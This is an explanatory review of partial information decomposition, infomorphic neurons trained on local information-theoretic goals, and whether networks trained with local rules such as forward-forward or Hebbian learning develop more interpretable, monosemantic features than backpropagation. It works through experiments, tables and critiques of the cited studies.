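Mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, cannot show how two inputs work together. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate this with an example of two letters. If both letters contain the same message, the information is redundant because either one is enough. If one contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the information is synergistic because neither reveals the message alone. The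 classical measure for such cases gives redundancy minus synergy, so a value of zero could mean that both are absent or that they are present in equal amounts.

Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition (PID) in 2010 to separate the two. PID splits what two inputs tell us about an output into four parts, called atoms: redundant information, information unique to each input, and synergistic information. The atoms have to fit three equations:

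- information from the first input = redundant + unique to the first
- information from the second input = redundant + unique to the second
- information from both together = redundant + both unique parts + synergistic

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual information. Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so PID also needs a definition of one atom, usually redundancy. In 2017 Michael Wibral and colleagues proposed that a neuron's goal could be a weighted sum of the atoms. Training a neuron on such a goal requires a definition of redundancy that gradient methods can use, which Makkeh, Wibral and Aaron Gutknecht supplied in 2021.

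### From a goal to a learning rule

The goal function for a neuron with two kinds of input is

G = a₁ × redundant + a₂ × unique to the main input + a₃ × unique to the context + a₄ × synergistic + a₅ × residual,

where the residual is the randomness in the output that neither input explains. The designer chooses the goal weights, a₁ to a₅. A positive goal weight rewards an atom and a negative one penalises it.

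The neuron itself imitates a pyramidal cell. It adds up its main inputs to get a number r and its context inputs to get a number c, each with its own connection weights, and then outputs 1 or −1 at random. In two of the experiments by Makkeh and colleagues, the probability of a 1 is

σ(r × (0.5 + σ(2rc))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If r is 1, the probability is 0.80 when c is 1, 0.73 when c is 0 and 0.65 when c is −1. If r is 0, the probability is one half whatever c is. The context can therefore make the neuron more or less decisive, but it cannot reverse the effect of the main input. This matters when the context is the correct label, because the network has to work without it after training.

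Training on a batch of examples has four steps:

1. Run the network and record r and c for every example.
2. Sort the values of r and c into bins and count how often each combination occurs.
3. Combine these counts with the neuron's output probabilities to calculate the atoms, and from them G.
4. Change the connection weights in the direction that raises G.

Each connection from a main input changes by the rate × the batch average of (f × the slope of the receiving neuron's response to r × the sending neuron's activity), where f depends on r, c, the goal weights and all the counts. The rule is local because every term is available at the connection or the receiving neuron, and it uses no error from later layers.

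It is still a poor model of a synapse. Makkeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for f is too complex and that storing the counts takes too much memory. The later networks of Schneider and colleagues use three kinds of input with 20 bins each, which gives 8,000 possible combinations, far more than the 1,024 examples in a batch. The calculation also treats the counts as fixed while the weights change. Schneider and colleagues say they have no strong argument for this in advance and justify it by the fact that the networks learn.

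### Three tasks with two inputs

Makkeh and colleagues tested the method on three small problems:

| Task | Main input | Context | Atom rewarded most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify digits | The image | One element of the correct label | Redundant | 89.7% accuracy |
| Find features | An image made of bars | The other neurons | Unique to the image | A different bar for almost every neuron |
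| Store patterns | One element of the pattern | The other neurons | Redundant | 35 patterns per 100 neurons |

The digit network has ten neurons, one for each digit. Each receives all 784 pixels and, during training, a signal that shows whether the image contains its own digit. Redundancy has a goal weight of 1. The unique atoms and synergy each have a weight of 0.1, which keeps neurons from settling on a constant output. Logistic regression, a standard one-layer classifier, reached 91.9% accuracy on the same images. The infomorphic network could not have done better, because without the label each neuron computes the same function of the image as logistic regression. The readable goal therefore lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and the single layer accounts for the rest of the errors.

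In the feature task, eight bars appeared independently in images of 8 × 8 pixels, much as in Foldiak's 1990 test. Occasionally two neurons learned the same bar, which was easy to spot from the atoms because those neurons had little unique information and a lot of redundancy. Neurons for easily confused digits had more information unique to the image, which means they were still passing on details unrelated to the label. In another small demonstration, Makkeh and colleagues produced simple error neurons, like those in predictive coding, by rewarding unique and synergistic information and penalising redundancy.

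The memory network stored 35 patterns per 100 neurons, compared with 14 for the classical Hopfield network, and it recalled patterns better until about 40% of their elements had been replaced at random. It was unreliable with very few patterns. With only three random patterns, for example, a quarter of the neurons have the same value in all of them. Their main input then carries no information, so these neurons have no redundancy to maximise.

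The digit network and the memory network use the same five goal weights. The first classifies images and the second completes patterns because their neurons receive inputs from different sources and respond to them differently. A person who knew only the goal could not tell which task a neuron was helping to solve.

### A larger memory, with and without PID

Blümel, Schneider and colleagues asked whether redundancy explains how associative memories work (*Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, 2025). They first measured the atoms in a classical Hopfield network of 500 neurons with Hebbian weights. Up to the network's capacity, most of the information in a neuron's output was redundant between the stored pattern and the input from other neurons. Beyond capacity, redundancy fell and information unique to the other neurons replaced it.

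They then trained neurons to maximise redundancy alone, using a simpler activation function than Makkeh and colleagues and smoother binning. Capacity rose to 159 patterns per 100 neurons, where the theoretical limit for such networks is 200. However, this figure counts a pattern as stored if the network stays in it when started there. Above about 80 patterns per 100 neurons, this network and those trained with other methods could repair almost no damage to a pattern. The extra capacity is therefore of little use for recalling a memory from a partial cue.

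Maximising the ordinary mutual information between a neuron's output and its target gave a capacity of 162, so PID was not needed to get this result. Blümel and colleagues argue that this goal works by raising redundancy indirectly. Their evidence is that when the network is overloaded, mutual information stays high while redundancy and accuracy fall together. They also proved that for neurons with a sharp threshold, successful recall is equivalent to maximal redundancy. The proof supports their explanation but also makes it less informative, because "high redundancy" means nearly the same thing as successful recall. If the stored pattern and the other neurons each determine a neuron's output, the network has recalled the pattern.

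A search over the goal weights found two goals that did slightly better, with capacities of 168 and 170. They describe different things for a neuron to do, so a good, readable goal is not necessarily the only one that fits. One penalises information unique to the target (−0.27) and synergy (−0.77). The other rewards information unique to the target (0.48) more than redundancy (0.25) and gives synergy almost no weight (0.04).

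### A third kind of input

A hidden layer needs more than two kinds of input. If every hidden neuron encodes as much as possible of the information the image shares with the whole label, the neurons all learn much the same thing. Backpropagation avoids this because the error it sends to each neuron already reflects what the others contribute. Schneider and colleagues instead gave each hidden neuron a third kind of input, the activity of other neurons in its layer.

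With three kinds of input, there are 18 atoms. One, for example, is the information that a neuron could get either from the image alone or from the label and the other neurons combined, but not from the label alone or the other neurons alone. Schneider and colleagues first chose a goal by reasoning. They combined the aims of the earlier digit and bar experiments in a single atom, the information that the image and the label share but the other neurons do not provide.

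Their network has one hidden layer and ten output neurons of the two-input kind. It processes each image twice so that the hidden neurons can respond to one another. With 100 hidden neurons and the hand-chosen goal, it reached 92.8% accuracy on handwritten digits. Optimising the goal weights raised this to 94.9%, about the same as an equivalent network trained with backpropagation.

At first, accuracy peaked at 500 hidden neurons and declined in larger layers, probably because too many neurons were influencing one another for their weights to settle. Limiting each neuron to 100 connections from other neurons in its layer largely solved this. With 2,000 hidden neurons, the network reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for backpropagation.

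On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a network with 100 hidden neurons reached 42.5% accuracy after a separate search for goal weights, against 42.2% for backpropagation. This is a weak test because deeper networks score far higher. It shows that the method can match backpropagation in a very small network, but not that it can learn good features for photographs. The network reached 41.1% with the goal found for digits, so that goal mostly carried over to photographs.

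In preliminary tests, networks with two hidden layers reached at most 97.7% accuracy on digits, only slightly more than a single layer of the same total size. Most of these networks also send the correct label to every hidden neuron, and the learning rule is local only if the label is available at each neuron. When feedback from the output neurons replaced the label, accuracy fell in a layer of 100 neurons, but larger layers still performed well.

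### Reading the goal weights

To find out which goal weights mattered, Schneider and colleagues set them to zero one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They then removed them cumulatively, starting with the least important. For digits, four weights were essential:

| Atom | Goal weight | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the image and the label, but not provided by the other neurons | 0.98 | Pass on relevant information that the other neurons lack |
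| Shared by the image and the other neurons, but not provided by the label | −0.99 | Do not repeat irrelevant information |
| Shared by all three | 0.33 | Repeat some relevant information |
| Available by combining the image with the label, or the image with the other neurons, but from none of them alone | −0.97 | Avoid information that requires such combinations |

The hand-chosen goal included only the first row. The search kept that row and added the others, including a moderate reward for repetition that people might not have thought of. On CIFAR-10 the first and third rows seemed to matter most, which suggests that some overlap between neurons is more useful for photographs than for digits.

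These sentences are far easier to read than a table of connection weights, but they describe the outcome of a large search. Schneider and colleagues ran six searches of 1,000 trials each for the digit task and used the resulting goal that worked best in larger layers. Most of the accuracy was achievable by reasoning alone, since the hand-chosen goal misclassified 7.2% of the digits and the search reduced this to 5.1%. On a harder task, where nobody could guess a good goal in advance, the sentences would only be an interpretation of what the search found.

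Schneider and colleagues also distinguish their kind of interpretability from explaining how a network solves a specific task. They write that infomorphic neurons show what kind of local processing a whole class of problems requires. All the hidden neurons in a layer have the same goal, so the goal cannot explain why one neuron responds to a loop and its neighbour to a diagonal stroke, or why the network mistook a particular 7 for a 1. In the network with 100 hidden neurons, those answers lie in the 78,400 connections from the image. Researchers would have to measure after training whether the neurons are monosemantic.

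The atoms may be more useful for finding faults. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the atoms could show which neurons contribute nothing to the task and which labels cause problems. The two neurons that learned the same bar are a small example of how this could work.

### What the atoms mean

Interpreting these goals depends on "redundant" and "unique" meaning roughly what they seem to mean. The usual test case is exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If both inputs are fair coin tosses, neither alone gives any information about the output, but together they determine it, so one would expect one bit of synergy and nothing else.

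The measure used in infomorphic networks gives a different answer. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, explain it with two observers who each see one input. Suppose both bits are 0, so the output is 0. Each observer can conclude that at least one of the bits is 0, and the measure counts this as their shared knowledge. It leaves three equally likely pairs, 00, 01 and 10, and only the first gives an output of 0. The shared knowledge has therefore lowered the probability of the true output from 1/2 to 1/3, and the redundancy is

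log₂((1/3) ÷ (1/2)) = −0.585 bits.

The other three pairs give the same value by symmetry. The three equations then determine the remaining atoms. Each input alone provides zero bits, so its unique information must be +0.585 to cancel the redundancy, and the synergy is 1 + 0.585 − 0.585 − 0.585 = 0.415. The last column applies the same calculation to a neuron that simply copies its first input:

| Atom (bits) | XOR, as expected | XOR, by this measure | Copy of the first input, by this measure |
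|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | −0.585 | 0.415 |
| Unique to the first input | 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Unique to the second input | 0 | 0.585 | −0.415 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Matthias and colleagues interpret negative values as misinformation, because anyone who guessed the output from the shared knowledge would do worse than chance. This interpretation is coherent, but it makes the goals harder to read. The XOR neuron and the copying neuron have the same amount of information unique to the first input. Under a goal that rewarded only this atom, as in the bar experiment, the two would score equally, even though the XOR neuron's output reveals nothing about that input by itself. This problem cannot arise in the bar experiment, because the context cannot reverse the effect of the image, so no neuron can compute XOR. The goal can be taken at face value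 there partly because the neuron's design excludes such cases.

A better measure would still leave some of these surprises. Ordinary mutual information is never negative, does not depend on how the outcomes are labeled, and can be summed over the parts of a target that has several. Matthias and colleagues proved that no PID can keep all three properties. Suppose the inputs are again two fair bits, and the target consists of the first bit and the XOR of both.

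The same target has two different redundancies, depending only on which part is considered first. Starting with the first bit gives zero redundancy, because the second input provides no information about that bit and, once the bit is known, the first input adds nothing about the XOR. Starting with the XOR gives one bit of redundancy. Neither input alone provides any information about the XOR, but once the XOR is known, either input is enough to work out the first bit. The measure in infomorphic networks avoids this contradiction by allowing negative atoms.

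Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, found a further problem that begins with three inputs, which is how many the hidden neurons of Schneider and colleagues have. They constructed two systems in which the natural value of every atom is clear. In both, three atoms are one bit each and the rest are zero. The target also has three bits in both systems, but in the second, one of them is the XOR of the other two. Because the inputs determine the target completely, the total information is three bits in the first system and two in the second. The atoms are identical, so no formula can recover the total from them.

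The atoms in infomorphic networks always add up to the total information, so with three inputs they cannot always have the natural meaning that Lyu and colleagues gave them. A single infomorphic neuron could not reproduce their example, because its output carries at most one bit. The result is still a reason to read the phrases in the table of goal weights cautiously, since they describe each atom as a separate piece of information.

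Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed approaches to PID, and researchers don't agree on which is best. Makkeh and colleagues chose theirs because gradient methods can use it, but another measure could give the same words different values. Blümel and colleagues found a similar pattern of redundancy in classical Hopfield networks when they used other measures, so the choice seems to matter little for that result.

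Matthias and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind infomorphic networks, reply that the goals work anyway, because networks trained on them learn several kinds of task even if people dispute whether the atoms measure redundancy or synergy. This is a good defence of PID as a training method. It gives much less support to the claim that the goals help people understand networks, since a network could learn just as well from a quantity that nobody could put into words.

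### Understanding the rule or the trained network

Infomorphic networks are relevant to a wider argument about what it takes to understand any network. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) pointed out that engineers specify an artificial network by its objective, architecture and learning rule, and argued that neuroscientists should try to describe brains in the same terms. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar case that year, conjecturing that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be far simpler than the resulting connections and responses.

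By that definition of understanding, people already understand networks trained by backpropagation, because the designers choose all three components. Infomorphic learning gives each neuron its own objective, whereas backpropagation uses one for the whole network. This helps anyone who wants to know how neurons divide up a task, or what would change if their objectives were different.

The usual reply is that a short learning rule can produce weights that nobody can summarise. Lillicrap and Kording accept this and propose studying the rule instead of the weights. That may satisfy a neuroscientist who wants to know how the cortex learns, but a doctor who wants to know why a network flagged a particular scan needs an explanation of the trained weights, which a description of the training can't provide.

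How an infomorphic network learns is only partly readable. Each neuron's goal can be stated in a sentence, but the formula that turns the goal into weight changes depends on a large table of counts. Schneider and colleagues think real neurons almost certainly could not compute this formula, but might pursue similar goals through simpler rules. They hope later work will connect such goals to known rules like Hebb's.

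In November 2026, Perin and colleagues published an automatic search for local rules. The equation it produces is also readable, because a person can interpret it term by term. Suppose the loss for a linear output neuron contains the term −(output × correct answer). Gradient descent on this term changes each weight by learning rate × correct answer × input, which is the Hebbian product with the correct answer in place of the neuron's own activity. The term's purpose and its effect on a synapse are both clear, and neither depends on a disputed definition of redundancy.

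As with the infomorphic goals, a search sets how much each term counts, and people interpret the result afterwards. The equations also don't determine what the network will learn from its data.

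## Whether locally trained networks have more readable features, 2019 to 2026

Even when a network's learning rule or goal is easy to understand, researchers have to examine its neurons after training to find out what they respond to. Several groups have found easily readable neurons in networks trained with local or partly local rules. Their experiments do not show that local learning was the cause, because the networks also differed in other ways that can make neurons more readable.

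### What a different rule could change

A learning rule that matches backpropagation's gradients exactly produces the same neurons, but if the match is only close, individual neurons may differ, because small differences can grow during training. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits from almost identical starting weights, with half the labels deliberately wrong. The trained networks disagreed on some test images, and beyond a certain point, making the starting weights more alike no longer reduced the disagreement.

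Networks trained with backpropagation also differ from one another when they start from different random weights. In Cohen and Gilmore's ten-layer networks, the activities of neurons in the same position were almost uncorrelated from one network to the next, although whole layers represented the images in similar ways. A rule that nearly matches backpropagation should therefore produce different individual neurons but about the same proportion of readable ones.

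This prediction applies to the weight mirror and the Kolen-Pollack method, and to predictive coding and equilibrium propagation when they match the gradient. Feedback alignment follows the gradient of the output loss less closely, so it could reach a different solution, but nothing in the method makes that solution more likely to be readable. Lillicrap and colleagues found that its hidden neurons developed features similar to those from backpropagation.

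The remaining rules, such as Hebbian rules and forward-forward, use a different objective. If networks trained with them have neurons that are easier to read, the objective may be the reason, and backpropagation can often train a network on the same objective. If an experiment changes both the objective and the way errors travel, its results can't show which of them mattered.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

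Many neurons in networks trained by backpropagation are hard to read because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one feature. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), gives the example of a curve detector, a feature that responds to images containing a curve. Ideally each feature would have its own neuron, but a network has a limited number of neurons. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several neurons.

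Two neurons can represent three features with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We can find out which feature is present by multiplying the layer's activity by each pattern, entry by entry, and adding the results. If only the second feature is present, the three sums are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative values leaves only the second feature. If the first two features appear together, the sum for each is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. The first neuron responds to all three features, so its activity alone reveals little about which ones are present.

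Neuroscientists have long studied neurons similar to polysemantic ones, and call the property mixed selectivity. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that neuroscientists have found benefits in it, such as flexibility, whereas people trying to interpret artificial networks mostly regard it as an obstacle. A brain that learns by local rules may therefore also have many polysemantic neurons.

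A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that separates the overlapping features. Its hidden layer usually has many more neurons than the layer under study. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct that layer's activity while a penalty keeps most of its hidden neurons inactive. In the example, three hidden neurons could learn one pattern each. The loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, as in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding.

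Sparse autoencoders have found readable features in large language models, but Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, point out that the data do not determine a unique set of features. The method also requires each feature to be a single direction in activation space, and some concepts may not take that form. Finally, it returns an unorganised list, with nothing to show how features such as "golden retriever", "dogs" and "animal scenes" are related.

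Some neurons in ordinary networks are readable. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, used backpropagation to train small networks to sort artificial patterns into ten classes. They counted a neuron as selective if its activity for every pattern in one class was clearly separate from its activity for all patterns in the other classes. Usually up to 10% of the hidden neurons were selective.

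The number of selective neurons depended heavily on how they trained the network. Dropout, a common technique that switches off a random share of neurons at each training step, raised the average from 18 to 74 when the share was 90%, so the number of readable neurons can differ fourfold without any change of learning rule. Networks with one output neuron for each class, as most classifiers have, had very few selective hidden neurons.

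### A forward-forward module that reads another network

In July 2026, Tang and colleagues made the most direct claim that local learning produces monosemantic neurons. They reasoned that local learning gives biological vision its hierarchy of selective neurons, so a biologically plausible algorithm might produce something similar in an artificial network.

The group-contrastive forward-forward method starts from the output of CLIP, a large network that links images with text. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and a three-layer module learns from these lists. A positive example is the sum of the lists for two images from the same broad category, such as two dogs, and a negative example is the sum of lists for images from different categories. Each layer learns to tell positive examples from negative ones, as in Hinton's forward-forward algorithm.

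The module also divides its neurons into groups, one for each category, and the category label decides which group processes an image during training. The groups share no weights, so on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the module consists of ten separate networks. For ImageNet, Tang and colleagues merged the 1,000 classes into about 300 categories.

They scored the trained neurons in four steps:

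1. Rank the evaluation images by the neuron's response and take the top 20.
2. Use CLIP to measure how similar these 20 images are to one another, and keep the neurons with the most similar images.
3. Have a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, write a caption for each image and then one sentence describing what the images have in common.
4. Have GPT-5.4-mini and a second model, Gemini-3-Flash, judge from each caption whether the sentence applies to that image.

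A neuron's score is the proportion of its images to which the sentence applies. For 430 selected neurons, the average was 0.829 with GPT-5.4-mini as judge and 0.824 with Gemini-3-Flash, or about 16.5 of 20 images. The two models' verdicts matched on 91.0% of the 8,600 images. Because most verdicts were positive, about 71% would have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.687, where 1 is perfect agreement.

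Tang and colleagues also describe a progression through the layers. One neuron in the first layer responded to eggnog. One in the second responded to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks, which all fasten or link things. One in the third responded to water in the background, whatever was in front of it. Tang and colleagues judged this hierarchy by eye and did not measure how abstract the neurons in each layer were.

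The scores are much weaker evidence than they look, because the second step keeps only neurons whose top images are already alike, and a sentence can usually describe what such images have in common. The scores therefore do not show what proportion of all the neurons are readable. It is also unclear how Tang and colleagues arrived at 430. They say they took the top 20 neurons from each layer, but that would give only 120 across three layers and two datasets.

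The top 20 images also cannot show that a neuron is monosemantic. A neuron that responded most strongly to dogs and slightly less strongly to trucks could get a perfect score. The judges saw captions of the same 20 images that the sentence was based on, so a vague sentence such as "an object outdoors" could also do well. Testing the sentence on new images, including some that barely activate the neuron, would expose both problems.

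Labels may account for some of the selectivity. Each negative example for a group of neurons includes an image from another category, so the neurons can tell positive from negative examples by learning what images in their own category have in common, which the labels have already specified. This contradicts Tang and colleagues' argument that a group never sees images from other categories and so has to find distinctions within its own.

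The readable features may also come from CLIP, which was trained with backpropagation. The module takes CLIP's output as its input, so it can use features that CLIP has already learned. Using CLIP to select the neurons makes the source of the readability even harder to identify, because images that CLIP represents similarly are likely to produce similar responses in the module.

Tang and colleagues also reported scores only for the group-contrastive module, and the appendix contains only more example images. For comparison, they could have scored a sparse autoencoder, a module of the same shape trained by backpropagation, or one with random weights in the same way, but they did not. They also did not test whether their neurons capture any concept that a sparse autoencoder would miss.

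In a separate experiment they trained whole networks from scratch with the method, which removes the dependence on CLIP:

| Accuracy (%) | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.8 | 87.9 | 91.7 | 65.9 |
| Group-contrastive forward-forward | 98.4 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 49.9 |

Tang and colleagues call these the best results of any forward-forward method, although another variant has reached 89.4% on CIFAR-10. Their experiment could have tested whether local learning by itself makes features more readable, but they did not report whether the neurons in these networks were monosemantic.

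### Visible prototypes

An older experiment did examine neurons trained on raw images with a local rule. In *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units* (2018; journal version 2019), Krotov and Hopfield extended Oja's rule to a layer of 2,000 competing neurons. For each image, the weights of the neuron with the strongest response move towards the image, and those of another highly ranked neuron move away from it. The other neurons' weights do not change. This stage uses no labels. They then fixed these weights and trained the output layer on labels with ordinary gradient descent.

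On handwritten digits, the network had a test error of 1.52%, compared with about 1.5% for a network of the same size trained entirely by backpropagation. When Krotov and Hopfield displayed a neuron's 784 weights as a picture, the locally trained neurons showed recognisable strokes and digit-like shapes, with positive weights where ink should be and negative weights where it should not. The weights from backpropagation looked like speckle and included large values at the edges of the image, where there is almost never any ink.

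Krotov and Hopfield displayed the first-layer weights of 20 randomly chosen neurons from each network as images and judged them by eye. The locally trained network had more recognisable images, and this is the clearest visual difference between a local rule and backpropagation at equal accuracy. But neurons with recognisable images were not always monosemantic. One responded to both 4s and 5s, and another to both 2s and 4s. Krotov and Hopfield concluded that the network spreads its representation over many neurons. The method also works only for the first layer, because weights in later layers do not correspond to pixels.

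On CIFAR-10 the local features again looked smoother, but the locally trained network's test error was 49.3%, compared with 44.7% for backpropagation. The locally trained network learned its features without labels and with competition between neurons. It also raised each hidden neuron's positive input to the tenth power, which exaggerates the strongest responses, while the backpropagation network left that input unchanged. Krotov and Hopfield did not train a network by backpropagation under the same conditions, so one cannot tell from their pictures whether the learning rule or one of these other differences made the features look smoother.

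### Sparse groups of neurons in forward-forward networks

One such comparison exists for forward-forward. In *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, first posted in 2023, Niccolò Tosato and colleagues found that each class of images activated its own small group of neurons, which they called an ensemble. Networks trained in the usual way by backpropagation typically did not show this pattern, but sparse groups could also appear in a network trained by backpropagation on the forward-forward objective. This suggests that the objective produces the sparsity, even without keeping errors within each layer.

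*Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes sparse activity, specialised neurons and clear boundaries between classes as consistent findings in this literature. *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm* (2023) investigated the cause of the sparsity by tracking a single layer of 2,000 neurons as it learned handwritten digits. After most updates, more than half of the images in a batch produced sparser activity than before, whether they came with the right label or a wrong one.

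A sparse group is easier to examine than a whole layer, but its neurons may still be hard to interpret. Forward-forward networks receive the label as part of their input during training, so a neuron may respond to a class without it being clear which property of the image it uses. *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023) used heat maps of the image regions that contribute to a class and concluded that the networks learn meaningful and complementary features. These maps show which regions are useful, but not whether each neuron responds to only one feature.

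### Greedy InfoMax with an added penalty

Greedy InfoMax passes no errors between its modules, yet its representations are difficult to analyse, according to *Smooth InfoMax* (Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas, 2024). This suggests that local training alone does not make a network readable. Denoodt and colleagues kept the separate modules and changed what each one learns.

In their version, a module turns a short piece of speech into a bell-shaped distribution for each of its outputs and then draws a value from it. A penalty pulls every distribution towards a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For one output with mean m and standard deviation s, the penalty is

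½ × (m² + s² − 1 − log s²),

multiplied by a strength that the designer chooses. It is zero for m = 0 and s = 1, and rises to 2 if m moves to 2. The penalty discourages gaps between the regions that different sounds occupy, so a small change in an output should correspond to a small change in the sound. It should also encourage each output to represent a separate property. Researchers can then vary one output at a time and use a decoder, a network trained to turn the outputs back into sound, to hear what it represents.

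Denoodt and colleagues report that this made the representations easier to analyse but reduced accuracy modestly. On recordings of people reading aloud, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 60.2% at identifying speech sounds and from 98.6% to 96.0% at identifying the speaker. It fell further for syllables in artificial speech, from 50.0% to 44.5%. Because both methods train their modules separately, any gain in readability comes from the penalty and the random outputs. Researchers could add the same penalty to a network trained by backpropagation throughout, and it comes from a type of network usually trained that way.

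### Hebbian terms in networks trained by backpropagation

Two other studies that associate Hebbian learning with readable features used backpropagation to train the network. *NM-Hebb* (Miličević and Grbić, 2025) added a penalty to one layer of an ordinary image classifier. The penalty is the squared difference between a filter's average activity and its average weight, where a filter is the set of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position. The strength of the penalty depends on the current classification loss. In a second phase, the network also learns to give images from the same class similar representations and images from different classes distinct ones.

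They examined ResNet-18 with three measures. A strong response means at least 80% of the filter's highest recorded response, so a filter that responds strongly to fewer images is more selective. The texture measure compares the area where a filter responds with an area that people have labelled as containing a texture. A filter passes if the overlap is at least 5% of the combined area. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

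| | Ordinary training | After the first phase | After both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters that look like noise | 64% | 28% | 18% |
| Images that produce a strong response | 48% | 27% | 19% |
| Filters that match a texture, out of 512 | 74 | 285 | 314 |

The number of texture filters rose from 58 to 201 on CIFAR-100 and from 65 to 225 on Tiny-ImageNet. These are large increases, and Miličević and Grbić applied the texture test to every filter in the final block. However, an overlap of 5% is a low standard, and almost no filters matched labelled colours, parts or objects.

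The results are weak evidence about local learning, because backpropagation computed all the weight changes. The penalty is only loosely Hebbian, since it contains no product of the sending and receiving neurons' activities. Accuracy rose from 88.7% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10, so the filters may match textures better because the network learned more. Removing only the Hebbian penalty and retraining would help show whether the penalty itself improved the match.

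*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a language model whose working memory consists of connections that strengthen by a Hebbian rule while the model processes a text. Certain connections strengthened whenever a particular concept came up, which the paper presents as evidence of monosemantic synapses. But the Hebbian changes store only what the current text contains. Backpropagation trained the lasting weights, which determine what the neurons respond to. The model's design also makes activity sparse and never negative, and either property could make a connection easier to interpret.

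### What comes along with local learning

Sparsity, competition, non-negative activity, modular wiring and labels recur throughout these experiments, and none of them requires a local rule. For example, researchers usually train sparse autoencoders with backpropagation.

The best theoretical argument comes from *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), in which James Whittington and colleagues proved that neurons tend to specialise in one factor each if their activity cannot be negative and the network has to keep its activity and weights small. Suppose two neurons represent two independent factors, such as an object's colour and position, and each factor is −1 or +1 equally often. Each neuron can represent one factor, or one neuron can represent the sum of the factors and the other their difference, both divided by √2. In both cases, each neuron's squared activity averages 1.

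If activity cannot be negative, each neuron needs a constant added to its activity. A neuron with one factor needs 1. A mixed neuron needs √2, about 1.41, because its two contributions can both be negative at the same time. The total squared activity of the two neurons then averages:

| | One factor per neuron | Both factors in each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Negative activity allowed | 2 | 2 |
| No negative activity | 4 | 6 |

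A penalty on activity now favours the readable arrangement. This argument applies however the network learns, and Whittington and colleagues demonstrated the effect in networks trained by backpropagation. However, it requires the factors to be independent. If two factors are correlated so that some combinations never occur, a mixed neuron may need a smaller constant, and the advantage can disappear.

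Inoue and colleagues tested this confound in their comparison of Hebbian learning and backpropagation, although they measured compression, not readability. Their Hebbian rule keeps weights and activities non-negative, so they also trained a network by backpropagation under the same restriction. For networks with one hidden layer and about 10% of the possible connections, the table shows how much information the network retained about its input for each unit of information about the correct answer:

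| Dataset | Backpropagation | Non-negative backpropagation | Hebbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVE | 214 | 22 | 21 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 19 | 18 | 12 |
| VGGSound100 | 25 | 18 | 21 |

On AVE, the restriction alone explains almost all of the difference, and the two non-negative networks were equally accurate, at about 59%. The Hebbian rule's advantage was that it still worked with five hidden layers, where non-negative backpropagation failed to learn without extra help. On raw handwritten digits, ordinary backpropagation was both more accurate and more compressed than the Hebbian rule.

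Wiring can also change what researchers see inside a network. Cohen and Gilmore added a rule inspired by the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, to networks trained by backpropagation. The rule, which training cannot change, arranges a layer's neurons in a grid and adjusts each neuron's output according to its own activity and the average activity of its eight neighbours in the layer's input. The neurons therefore interact locally, but the network still learns by backpropagation, which is not a local learning rule.

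In a ten-layer network for handwritten digits, the hidden activity changed from speckle to smooth shapes, which resembled the digit in the early layers. Its smoothness rose from 0.09 to 0.96 on a scale of 0 to 1. Networks trained from different starting weights also came to match neuron by neuron, with a correlation of 0.82 in the last hidden layer. A simple blur reproduced some of the spatial organisation, so some of it does not depend on the particular learning rule.

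Cohen and Gilmore tested whether the new structure reflected which parts of the image the networks used. In a convolutional network with the rule, replacing pixels of the digit with noise reduced accuracy to 60.5%, while replacing the same number of background pixels left it at 96.3%. The ordinary network was more sensitive to the background, with 74.4% accuracy when the noise was on the digit and 67.0% when it was on the background. The ten-layer network failed this test because background noise reduced its accuracy more than noise on the digit did, even though standard heat maps highlighted the digit. Smooth activity can therefore look meaningful without showing what a network relies on, and it does not show that any neuron is monosemantic.

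### A fair test

A fair test would train the same network on the same images in three ways. The first copy would use a local rule such as forward-forward. The second would use backpropagation to minimise the sum of the same layer objectives, so that errors could pass between layers. Any difference between these two would come from locality. The third would use backpropagation on the ordinary classification loss, with the same limits on sparsity and negative activity. Comparing it with the second would show the effect of the objective.

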